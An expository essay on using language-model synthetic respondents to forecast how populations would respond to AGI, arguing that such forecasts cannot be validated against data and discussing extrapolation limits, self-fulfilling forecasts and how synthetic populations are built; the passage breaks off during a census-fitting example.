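# Simulating how populations would adapt to AGI when no real responses exist to check against

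## What it would mean to predict a population's response to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Its arrival would affect most people's jobs, and governments and companies would like to predict how the public would respond, including who would retrain or retire, who would welcome the change, and how many would want the technology banned. Some researchers propose making these predictions by asking simulated people.

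The simulation usually runs on a language model, an AI system that has learned to predict text. A researcher describes a person to the model (say, a 52-year-old payroll clerk in Ohio who dislikes her bank's chatbot) and instructs it to answer as she would. This simulated person is called a synthetic respondent. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) cites an early example by Argyle and colleagues, who in 2023 gave GPT-3 rich life stories and compared the resulting "silicon samples" with human survey answers. A synthetic population consists of thousands of synthetic respondents whose mix of traits matches a real country's.

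Researchers can check a simulated population's answers about the present by asking real people the same questions. They can't do this for AGI, because no society has lived through its arrival. "The public's response to AGI" also needs a more specific definition before anyone can predict it.

### Which event?

People who follow the field closely disagree on whether AGI already exists. In September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a threshold. There is also no generally accepted test for AGI. A month later Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026).

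Disagreement about AGI is only partly about what the machines can do. AI now does a good deal of expert work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, noted that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. People who accept all of this still disagree about what "AGI" means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came with the first systems to master language, while the AI researcher Joscha Bach replied in effect that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the same pattern in an older dispute, over a 2023 claim to have seen "sparks" of AGI in a model. Both sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as AGI.

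This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to predict a public reaction. "A year after AGI" means roughly September 2027 by Brockman's reckoning and 2029 or 2030 by Hassabis's.

Choosing a published definition of AGI is of limited help because the definitions describe different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, defines AGI as a system that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system that matches a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57% overall and zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and his colleagues say that the score does not directly predict automation. A system could therefore take over most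 of a country's payroll work and still score below 100%, and I expect payroll clerks would care more about the loss of that work than about the score.

Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between the moment a capability first exists, the moment firms and households start using it, and the moment it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. Sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. The gap between release and use can be much shorter, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Even specialists' forecasts depend heavily on how the event is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND report cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. In wargames that RAND ran in 2024, the players' policy recommendations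 varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

So it is better to leave the label out of the question and describe the event by what people would notice. The following example, the office-work case, does this:

*An AI service becomes able to do nearly all office work at a tenth of the wage cost. What share of office workers would back a ban on it a year later?*

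The case specifies what the service can do, what it costs, who answers and when, but it leaves many other conditions open. After that year, half the country's firms might have bought the service, or almost none. Laid-off workers might be receiving generous benefits or nothing. A forecaster can include such conditions in the event, which makes the prediction narrower, or average over them, which requires a probability for each possibility.

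### The response distribution

Social adaptation here means the changes over time in a population's attitudes, conduct and institutions in response to a new condition. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) instead uses the term to mean adjusting society to reduce the harm that follows once AI capabilities spread, which makes adaptation a goal. Here the term is descriptive and implies no approval, so panic buying, a badly drafted ban and sullen resignation all count as adaptation if they are what people do.

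A response distribution is a snapshot of this process. It gives the shares of a population that would respond in each possible way to a stated event. In symbols, the basic quantity is

P(response | person, event, time)

where the bar means "given". Read it as follows: among people who fit a certain description, facing this event, at this time after it, what fraction would respond in this way? To get the figure for a whole population, one takes the fraction for each kind of person, multiplies it by that kind's share of the population, and adds up. Suppose that 70% of office workers are clerical staff and 30% are managers, and that a year into the office-work case half the clerical staff and a fifth of the managers would back a ban. The overall share is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%.

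The prediction depends heavily on what the description of a "person" includes. Census traits such as age and income are obvious candidates. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, used its own survey to study what goes along with worry about AI and jobs. Its *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* attributes only about 16 to 17% of what the analysis explains to people's characteristics, about 45 to 47% to their other beliefs about AI and work, and most of the remainder to their use of AI. If the same holds for bans, a description limited to age, income and job will miss most of what separates one person from another. Beliefs and habits are also the parts of the description that a year of cheap artificial office workers would be most likely to change.

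### How far apart two distributions are

Judging how close a prediction was requires a measure of distance. A common choice is the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares for each possible answer.

TVD = ½ × Σ |p(answer) − q(answer)|

Here are two made-up distributions for the office-work case, one for real office workers a year after the event and one from a simulation.

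| Answer | Real workers | Simulated workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would back a ban | 41% | 53% | 12 points |
| Would oppose a ban | 39% | 35% | 4 points |
| Unsure | 20% | 12% | 8 points |

The differences sum to 24 points, so the TVD is 12 points, or 0.12. Identical distributions have a TVD of 0, and distributions with no answer in common have a TVD of 1. There is a handy way to picture the number: 12 of every 100 simulated workers would have to change their answer for the two columns to agree. (The halving is there because each switch shows up twice, once in the answer a worker leaves and once in the answer the worker moves to.)

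TVD ignores the order of the answers. On a scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", a simulation that shifts ten people's answers by one step gets the same penalty as one that shifts them from one end to the other. TVD also compares only the distributions it is given, so a close match for the whole population can hide large errors within subgroups.

### Four different things to predict

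"How would people respond?" can be a request for any of these:

| Object of the prediction | In the office-work case |
|---|---|
| The overall share | What percentage of all office workers would back the ban after a year? |
| A difference between groups | How much more support would there be among clerical staff than among managers? |
| The effect of changing one feature of the event | How would support move if the service cost half the wage instead of a tenth, with all else the same? |
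| The course over years | Would support climb, peak or fade between the first month and the fifth year? |

A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the earlier example, clerical staff were at 50% and managers at 20%. A simulation that put both groups at 41% would get the overall share exactly right but miss the 30-point gap between them. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) recounts a similar problem that Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024. Simulated survey answers can match broad averages while varying too little, and the statistical relations between people's traits and their answers differ from those in human surveys. Real gaps between groups can be modest. EIG found that workers who earn under $50,000 a year, and those affiliated with the Democratic party, were 8 to 9 percentage points more likely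 to worry about AI's effect on their own careers. A simulation with errors of ten points per group could easily get the direction of such a gap wrong.

A simulation can also fail in the opposite way, by getting the levels wrong and the effect right. Suppose that doubling or tripling the price of the service would cut real support for a ban from 41% to 30%, and that the simulation shows it falling from 53% to 42%. Both simulated levels are 12 points too high, but the 11-point drop is correct. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) describes research with a similar pattern. GPT-4 predicted the effects of 476 experimental treatments on Americans with a correlation of 0.85, while language models in general match the spread of human answers poorly. The correlation doesn't show that the predicted effects were the right size, since doubling all of them would leave it unchanged.

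Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults to rate a selection from 940 occupations twice, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations in which the public supported automation rose from 30% to 58%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Resistance fell for jobs such as clerks and data-entry keyers, but not for clergy and childcare workers. This is the closest anyone has come to asking real people about the office-work case, and it suggests that support for a ban might be lower than today's unease implies. But quality and cost changed together, so we can't infer what a tenfold price cut alone would do. The raters were also members of the general public, mostly judging other people's jobs.

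A single figure doesn't show how a population's response changes over years. Support of 41% after twelve months could be rising as a movement begins or falling as a scare fades, and a government deciding whether to legislate would want to know which.

In *Social Physics*, a manifesto for quantitative research on collective behavior, Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state whether a claim is a description, a forecast, a causal effect or something else, and to report results for subgroups as well as averages. I think studies that simulate populations should do at least this much. "The simulation matched the public" has no clear meaning until researchers specify which kind of claim they are making.

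### Saying and doing

"Back a ban" can mean ticking a box in a survey, signing a petition, voting in a referendum or going on strike. The share of office workers who do each will differ, because some of these actions demand more of them than others. A worker who tells a pollster that the service should be illegal may well still use it to finish a report.

What people expect can also differ from what happens to them. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, yet job postings and layoffs in the more exposed occupations showed no statistically significant response to the technology's spread. This finding compares beliefs with outcomes and doesn't measure behavior, but it is a reason not to infer the state of the labor market from a survey of workers' expectations, or the reverse.

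Synthetic respondents make it easy to confuse opinion with conduct, because they can only make statements about either. A synthetic respondent can say whether it supports a ban or whether it would strike, but it doesn't actually strike. Conduct matters at least as much as opinion for the overall course of social adaptation, because strikes and votes change institutions in a way that survey answers alone do not.

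### Measuring, forecasting and exploring

One can want a number like "53% would back a ban" for quite different purposes, and the evidence it needs depends on the purpose.

Measuring opinion means finding out what people think now. In *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, the sociologist Jeff Dixon describes a survey he commissioned from the polling company YouGov, which between July 30 and August 4, 2026, asked 1,250 American workers about their experience of AI and their attitudes to it. To trust such a measurement, we need evidence that the sample resembles the population and that people understood the questions as intended. In a random sample of that size, a share near one half would fall within about 3 percentage points of the true figure 95% of the time. An online panel adds more error if its members differ from other workers.

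Forecasting means saying what people will think or do later, under conditions that do not hold yet. Even with a perfect sample, a forecast needs support from a record of earlier forecasts, made by the same method on similar questions and compared with the outcomes. There are no outcomes yet for the response to AGI.

Exploring means working out what could happen, usually in order to prepare. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts this way, and compare it to defense planners preparing for an attack without first agreeing on how likely it is. A labor ministry could take a simulation in which 53% of office workers demand a ban, ask how it would respond, and discover that it has no plan, all without believing the 53%. It would need a coherent scenario and a range of alternatives, including some in which hardly anyone objects.

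The categories are easiest to confuse when researchers ask real people about an imaginary event. Friis and Riley's 58% measures what Americans said about a hypothetical AI, and as far as I can see it is a good measurement. Treating it as a forecast of what they will say about a real one also requires assuming that people know how they would react.

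## Why forecasts of the response cannot be checked against data

Suppose a research group predicts that 53% of office workers will back a ban on the cheap AI service a year after it appears. The figure may be right, but nobody can find out beforehand how much to trust it. The argument for this has four premises.

1. To validate a forecasting method, researchers need outcomes from the kind of situation it forecasts.
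2. No population has lived through the arrival of AGI, so those outcomes don't exist.
3. The evidence that people use instead (present attitudes, answers to hypothetical questions, past upheavals) has an unknown relation to the response.
4. Forecasts, and the policies that follow from them, can change the response.

If all four premises hold, no one can use data to establish how accurate a forecast of the response is until AGI has arrived. Such a forecast may still come true, and some forecasts are plainly worse than others, for instance because they get today's opinion wrong. Each premise faces a serious objection, and a couple of the objections partly succeed.

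### Validation needs outcomes

In the early 1990s, American agencies wanted to know whether nuclear waste buried under Yucca Mountain in Nevada would stay there for thousands of years. Nobody could observe the site for that long, so modelers compared their simulations with laboratory tests, measurements at the site and similar natural formations, and called a good match "validation". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz objected in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994) that such a match shows only that two sets of results are consistent, not that the model represents the mountain accurately.

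They argue in part that natural systems are open, meaning that things outside the model affect what happens. They give the example of a writer who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the writer goes out because of a death in the family, so the promise was sincere but incomplete. A model of the public's reaction to AGI will be incomplete in the same way, since it will leave out any war, recession or scandal that occurs at the same time.

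Different models can also fit the same data, and errors inside one model can cancel out. For example, a simulation of office workers could match today's polls exactly if it overstated how many of them have noticed AI layoffs and understated how angry the layoffs make them. Once everybody had noticed the layoffs, only the second error would remain, and the simulation would predict too little anger.

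A good fit to past data doesn't offer much protection against a wrong forecast either. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five follow-up studies that compared the predictions of groundwater models with what later happened. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. In several cases, the modelers had tuned them on short runs of data that missed much of the natural variation. Polling about chatbots also covers a short period, roughly four years.

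A critic can reply that this argument would also count against models people sensibly use, such as weather forecasts. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify or validate a model of any natural system, and they suspect the same of many economic models, so the problem would not be unique to AGI. Modelers also disagree about validation. Rykiel (1996) found the statements in the ecological literature confusing and often incompatible: some authors treat validation as essential, some think it impossible, and others hold that a model can only be shown to be invalid.

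Much of this dispute is over the word "validation". Oreskes and colleagues argue that no test can show that a model accurately represents reality. In a weaker and more useful sense, validation means comparing a model's output with real outcomes of the kind it is meant to predict. Meteorologists routinely take the days on which they gave a 70% chance of rain and count how many were wet. The count measures how far off the forecasts tend to be, provided that next month resembles the months already scored, though it doesn't prove that their model of the atmosphere is true. The argument about AGI needs only this weaker sense, because there are no real responses to AGI to compare with a model's output.

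Oreskes and colleagues do allow for degrees of "confirmation". The more tests a model passes, and the more varied they are, the more probable it is that the ideas behind it are sound. A simulation that had correctly reproduced the public's reaction to COVID-19 and to a few elections would deserve more trust than an untested one. How much that should increase trust in its forecasts about AGI depends on how closely AGI resembles a pandemic or an election.

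### Is the public already responding?

AI is already changing people's lives, and their reactions could arguably be used to check forecasts. In 2026 Americans told pollsters what they thought of AI, voted on data centers and changed what they studied.

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 American adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research ran from September 24 to 28. In it, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace about right. The "too quickly" group included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The margin of sampling error was 2.9 points, so this is a good measurement of the public mood. But the respondents were judging the pace of AI as they know it, and a person can find the pace too fast and still oppose a ban. Two other results may be more useful for predicting a later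 response. About eight in ten wanted the government to give priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, so people are likely to rally around those issues. And 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Opinions that aren't yet tied to a party could change a lot once party leaders take sides.

Votes are stronger evidence than poll answers. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 40 results in favor of limits. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centers. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal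 to require a review of certain developments.

These results also agree with earlier polling, so in this case polls were a decent guide to how people voted. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that in May seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of an AI data center in their area, and 48% of all respondents strongly opposed it. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data center development in November.

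It is less clear that they were voting on AI. The worries listed in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) are about water, electricity, land and noise, and an organizer in Florida told Mahoney that people on the doorstep kept bringing up their utility bills. A data center that did no AI work would raise the same complaints, and a town can keep data centers out and still use AI services. The towns were also not a random sample. Ohio alone had 21 of the 41 measures, and more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so many of these votes took place where opponents had already organized. Opinion was also still changing. In September, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found that views had worsened since January and that many people were unsure or unfamiliar with the subject.

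The third kind of evidence comes from college enrollment. In fall 2026, enrollment in computer and information science dropped by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total enrollment was almost flat, and health programs at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%, so a general move away from college does not explain the drop. Because a degree is expensive and hard to undo, choosing one is a more serious act than answering a survey. Students' behavior can also hold steady while opinion changes. Barshay (2026), in *Americans may have soured on college*, notes that Americans' opinion of college has changed much more than their behavior, and that the number of students rose between 2022 and 2024.

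The Clearinghouse does not explain why students left computer science, and its figures are preliminary. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026), which covers fall enrollment as a whole, lists affordability and new limits on federal graduate loans alongside uncertainty about AI in tech fields. Even if AI caused the whole drop, these students were reacting to their own forecast of the market for programmers. A 19-year-old who switches to nursing also has options that a 52-year-old payroll clerk lacks.

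All of this is a response to something less than the event in the office-work case. Even if AGI arrived in September 2026, as Greg Brockman says, there are only three months of reactions to study.

The objection has more force if AGI arrives gradually. Forecasters could then predict each year's polls and votes from the previous year's, score their predictions, and build up a record as AI takes over more work. That would be real validation and well worth doing. But it would only validate forecasts one year ahead, and a labor ministry planning a retraining program needs to look further. The record would also be a poor guide if the response changed suddenly, for example when layoffs first reached most people's families.

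### Present attitudes and imagined reactions

Without data on how people respond to AGI, forecasters have to use related data, most obviously current attitudes toward AI. Seth Herd argues in *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI* that these attitudes are a poor guide. Herd thinks most people have rarely considered a superhuman machine that pursues goals. Those who dismiss the danger, in Herd's view, mostly picture existing chatbots or assume AGI is a long way off, so visible evidence of it could change their minds quickly. Herd compares this to COVID-19, when a few people became very worried and forcefully urged others to worry too, and average attitudes changed dramatically within weeks.

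Herd concedes in a footnote that attitudes toward current AI are some evidence about attitudes toward AGI, "but not much". That seems right, since a country in which 64% of adults think AI is moving too fast is presumably more likely to resist AGI than one in which 8% do. But nobody knows how to convert current attitudes into a forecast of later ones. Today's 64% might go with 30% support for a ban after AGI arrives, or with 70%. A commenter on the post expected that between 10% and 50% of people would end up wanting to ban AI at any cost, which is about as narrow a range as present attitudes can support.

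Herd was writing when language models could do little except answer questions. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, but the AP-NORC figures look like unease rather than panic. Today's agents may not yet be alarming enough to set off the change Herd expects, or the public may be less excitable than Herd supposed. We can't tell from current polls which explanation is right.

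Researchers can instead describe AGI to people and ask how they would react, much as Friis and Riley did. Such questions are prone to what economists call hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when something depends on it. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what people actually paid. The median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35, but in some studies the overstatement was many times larger.

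People also misjudge how they will feel. In a 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after a tenure decision. They expected to be much less happy if they were denied tenure, but former colleagues who had been denied it were about as happy as those who had received it. Predictions about behavior can fail even more completely. In a 2001 study, Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance asked young women how they would respond if a job interviewer asked them sexually harassing questions, and most said they would refuse to answer at least one. When the researchers staged such interviews, every woman answered every question. An office worker who tells a pollster that she would go on strike over AI is making the same kind of prediction about her own behavior.

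These biases are hard to correct for because their size may differ for AGI. If people overstate what they would pay by about a third, their answers can be divided by 1.35, but researchers estimated that figure from decisions about goods that people could picture fairly well. Even the direction of the bias is uncertain. If people overstate what they would do, as the women in the interview study did, fewer workers will act against AGI than say they will. If they overestimate how miserable a setback will make them, they will also be less upset than they expect. Herd's argument implies instead that people will be more alarmed than they expect, because they can't picture AGI. Correcting simulated answers with human ones has the same problem, since the humans are also imagining the event.

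### Past upheavals and the range of the data

We do have real responses to earlier automation, and one of the closest precedents for the office-work case is the telephone exchange. Between 1920 and 1940, mechanical switches replaced human operators in many American cities. Operating a switchboard was then one of the most common jobs for young women. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that ten years later, operators who had lost their jobs this way were more likely to be in lower-paid work or out of work. Younger women who would once have become operators mostly found other jobs, many as secretaries.

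The switch to mechanical exchanges may not show that office workers would also cope after a painful decade. That switch eliminated one occupation while others were growing, whereas the AI service would take over most office jobs at once, including the secretaries'.

The political scientists King and Zeng proposed a test for questions of this sort in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006). They start from the observation that a statistical model will produce an answer to any question. If a model implies that one more year of education raises a person's income by $1,000, it also implies that fifty more years would raise it by $50,000. The second answer is silly, but the model's standard output doesn't flag it. The reported margin of error widens far from the data, but it is calculated on the assumption that the model is right.

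They then prove that answers depend more on the choice of model the further the question lies from the data. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that agree about where the data are. For a question x, the difference between their answers obeys

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × (distance from x to the data)

where L₁ and L₂ are the steepest slopes that the two models allow. As an illustration, suppose that AI does 20% of office work today, that two models agree about current support for a ban, and that in either model support can move by at most half a point for each further point of office work that AI takes over. When AI does 30% of office work, the models can disagree by at most 10 points. At 95% they can disagree by up to 75. These are ceilings, and two models may well happen to agree far from the data. The proof also assumes that neither model contains a sudden jump. Herd's scenario is a sudden jump,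 and if a model allows for one, even the ceiling of 75 points no longer applies.

King and Zeng decide whether a question is too far from the data by checking whether it falls inside the data's convex hull. With one variable, the hull is the range from the lowest observed value to the highest. With two, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points on a scatter plot, and the same idea extends to any number of variables. Answering a question inside the hull requires interpolation between known cases, while answering one outside it requires extrapolation, which is usually riskier.

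King and Zeng tried this on a large data set about countries and their governments. The question of what would have happened if Poland had become an autocracy in 1990 lies inside the hull, because the data include autocracies that resembled Poland in other respects. The same question about Canada in 1996 lies outside, because no autocracy was enough like Canada. They also measured how much of the data was close to each question, meaning within a tenth of the distance across the data set, averaged over the variables. About a quarter was that close for Hungary becoming a full democracy in 1989, and practically none for Saudi Arabia becoming one in 1996. Political scientists had routinely been asking such questions, but when King and Zeng switched every full democracy to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy, 71.6% of the 5,814 resulting questions required extrapolation.

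The office-work case fails the test because no country has had an AI service that capable or that cheap. A point outside the observed range of any one variable is outside the hull, even if its other values are ordinary. Choosing the model more carefully doesn't help, because there are no observations outside the hull to compare the models with. King and Zeng say that better data, better theory or a different question could help.

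A forecaster can get around the test by describing the event differently. If AGI is described only as "a year of 15% unemployment", it falls well within past experience, because unemployment in the United States reached about 25% in 1933. That description may be right, but it assumes that people respond to unemployment in the same way whether a banking crisis or a machine caused it, which is the assumption that needs testing. King and Zeng's method takes the list of variables as given, so it can't be used to check whether the list is right.

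Nicholas Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides raised a different objection in 2008 and proposed other measures, which rely on assumptions about how the data were generated. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, reply that if those assumptions are correct, the alternative measures are appropriate and their own test may be too cautious, but that observational data can't show whether the assumptions are correct. Their reply seems fair. Engineers send probes to places no probe has visited because they trust the theory of gravity, but no theory of public opinion warrants that much trust.

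### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of people's behavior, unlike a forecast of a planet's orbit, can change the outcome because people may read it and react. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief leads people to act in ways that make it true. If newspapers report that 60% of office workers will demand a ban on the AI service, workers who had thought a ban hopeless may join the campaign. A forecast can also prove false because people read it, for example if the government sees the 60% figure and offers generous severance pay, which reduces support for the ban.

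A public forecast can be accurate even if publishing it changes the outcome. Herbert Simon proved this in 1954, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in a separate paper. Let p be the published forecast and f(p) the share that would really back the ban after people had read it. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p. On a graph of f(p) against p, with both axes running from 0 to 100%, the correct forecasts are the points where the curve meets the diagonal. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal at least once.

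Say that 60% of workers would back the ban if nobody published a forecast, and that for every 10 points in the published figure the government adds enough severance pay to reduce support by 5 points. Then

f(p) = 60% − 0.5 × p

If the forecasters publish 60%, real support is 30%. If they publish 30%, it is 45%. If they publish 40%, it is also 40%, so the forecast is correct.

The result requires the reaction to the forecast to be continuous. Suppose the government does nothing unless the forecast exceeds 50%, and then introduces a severance package that reduces support from 60% to 30%. Any forecast above 50% produces an outcome of 30%, and any other forecast produces 60%, so no published figure can be correct. Governments often act in this all-or-nothing way. More than one forecast could also prove correct if published, for example if a forecast of 20% discourages campaigners and one of 60%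 encourages them. The forecasters then partly choose the outcome by choosing what to publish. The proof also assumes that the public sees a single forecast, when it might see a dozen.

Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a correct forecast exists. The biggest difficulty is that finding it requires knowing f, how people would respond to AGI under every forecast that someone might publish, which is more than the original question asked for.

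Policy changes raise a related problem, known as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical relation that holds under one policy may fail under another, because people adjust their decisions to the policy they expect. For some years, higher inflation had gone together with lower unemployment. When governments tried to exploit this by accepting more inflation, workers and firms came to expect it, and the relation no longer held. A ministry that tests a severance scheme on simulated workers could make a similar mistake. Office workers today look for a new job when they see layoffs coming, but they might stay if leaving early meant forfeiting a large payment. Lucas's remedy was to model people's goals and constraints instead of their habits. Language models might have learned enough about human goals to do this, but that would need testing too.

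Machine learning researchers study a more general version of the problem, which Juan Perdomo and colleagues named performative prediction in 2020. When a bank uses a model to set interest rates, for example, the rates affect who repays, so the model changes the data the bank will later use to judge it. The usual response is to retrain the model repeatedly on the new data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, this process converges if the model doesn't affect the data too strongly. In the severance example, if the forecasters start at 60% and publish each outcome as their next forecast, the figures run 60, 30, 45, 37.5, 41.25, and converge on 40. If each extra point in the forecast lowered support by more than a point, the swings would grow instead.

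A country will go through the arrival of AGI only once, so its forecasters cannot reduce their errors over many rounds, as a bank can.

Researchers can seal a forecast until after the event so that it doesn't influence the response. This lets them score the method fairly, but a ministry can't use a sealed forecast to prepare. When people act on a published forecast, its accuracy is hard to judge even afterwards. If the forecast is that 60% of workers will back a ban, the government raises severance pay in response, and 30% then back the ban, the forecast looks 30 points too high. Yet it may have been exactly right about what would have happened without the increase in severance pay.

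### How much error the data leave open

Mathematics can put a number on what is missing. Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems*, prove a lower limit on the error of any estimate when two models explain the available data about equally well. Let Δ be the gap between the two models' answers to the question of interest, and let TVD be the total variation distance between what they imply for observable data. Then, whatever method someone uses to turn the data into an estimate,

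worst-case average squared error ≥ (Δ² / 4) × (1 − TVD)

"Worst-case" means the larger of the method's error if the first model is true and its error if the second is true.

In the office-work case, suppose that in one model resentment builds up as machines take over more of the work, and the model predicts that 60% will back a ban. In the other, resentment fades as people get used to cheap services, and 20% back it. Both models fit every poll, vote and enrollment figure that exists today equally well, so the TVD is 0. Δ is 40 points, or 0.4, so the squared error is at least 0.16 / 4 = 0.04. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so no method can guarantee a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) below 20 points.

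In this extreme case, the data look the same under both models, so they can't help anyone choose between them. The safest estimate is 40%, which is 20 points off whichever model is true, because any other estimate is further from one of the two answers. When the TVD is above 0, some possible data sets favor one of the models, and the limit falls.

| TVD between the models' implications for the data | Root-mean-square error that no method can guarantee to beat |
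|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 14 points |
| 0.9 | 6 points |
| 1 | 0 points |

The TVD here compares whole data sets, so it can rise as the data set grows. Suppose the two models made different predictions about something researchers can observe now, with 41% of workers answering yes to a poll question under one model and 51% under the other. The TVD is only 0.10 for a single respondent, but it is above 0.99 for a poll of 1,000, which would almost certainly show which model was wrong. If the models make the same predictions about everything observable, the TVD stays at 0 however many people the pollsters reach. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that even unlimited data of the kind available would not single out one answer. A larger language model or a million extra synthetic respondents would not help, because neither adds an observation of real people on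 which the two models' predictions differ. A study of a town whose main employer had already automated its offices might provide one.

Zhang and colleagues state their result for hidden changes in individual users of online platforms. Suppose a platform records a user's state at two moments but not in between. The records are identical whether the user changed and then changed back or never changed. They say the limit doesn't concern predictions of what users will post next, so applying it to AGI is an extension. The algebra still applies, because it requires only two models, a number on which they differ and the data that each implies. For AGI, however, the limit lasts only until data from the event come in, whereas a user's unrecorded change of mind may stay hidden for good.

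The limit also depends on taking both models seriously. Someone who gives the 60% model a 90% chance of being true, and the 20% model a 10% chance, would do best to estimate 56%, with an expected root-mean-square error of 12 points instead of 20. That is a reasonable way to make a decision, but the 90% has to come from theory or judgment because the data fit both models equally well. If the 20% model is true, the estimate will be 36 points too high.

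## How synthetic populations are built and why they are proposed

Researchers who hope to make up for the missing data with a synthetic population start by matching it to the census. They then describe each simulated person to a language model, collect its answers, let those answers change the simulated world, and introduce the event they want to study. Data can guide much of this work when the subject is familiar, but for AGI the modeler has to supply an assumption at every step.

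### Two older traditions

Transport planners built synthetic populations long before they had language models. Census offices publish totals, such as how many people in a district are under 45, but keep most individual records confidential. A traffic model needs individuals who live in one place and work in another. In 1996 Beckman and colleagues created artificial households for such a model by combining census totals with a sample of anonymized records. Policy analysts use similar populations to estimate, for example, who would lose money under a new tax. *Calibrating the Instrument* (Degli Esposti, 2026) points out that these populations specify who people are but not how they think.

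Agent-based models come from a different tradition. They simulate many individuals who act on one another, usually by fixed rules, and produce collective patterns. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling put two groups on a grid and let people move if too few of their neighbors belonged to their own group. The groups separate into blocks even if everyone is content with only three-eighths of their neighbors being like them. In 1996 Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published Sugarscape, in which simulated people forage for sugar and end up with very unequal wealth.

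The simulated people in Schelling's model have almost no psychology, so it is easy to understand how the model works. A researcher can change the threshold and see what happens. Language models give simulated people something like a psychology, but they make the simulation harder to understand. *Too Human to Model* (2025) argues that people simulated this way are too detailed to serve as an abstraction and too artificial to explain anything.

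*FABLES* (Hradec, Ostlaender and Bernini, 2023), from the European Commission's research center, was an early attempt to join the two traditions. It took people from an existing synthetic population, with homes, workplaces and daily schedules. It used language models to give them personalities, memories and phones with contact lists, then put them through a simulated flood.

### Step 1: Match the census

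The standard way to match a synthetic population to census totals is iterative proportional fitting, which W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published in 1940. The method starts with a sample that shows how traits occur together and rescales it until its totals match the census.

Suppose a survey of 100 workers records their age and whether they work in an office. The census shows that of every 1,000 workers, 600 are under 45 and 400 are 45 or older, while 400 work in offices and 600 work elsewhere. Each round of fitting first scales the counts in each age group to match the census totals, then does the same for office and non-office workers.

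| | Under 45, office | Under 45, other | 45 and over, office | 45 and over, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Round 1, ages matched | 360 | 240 | 160 | 240 |
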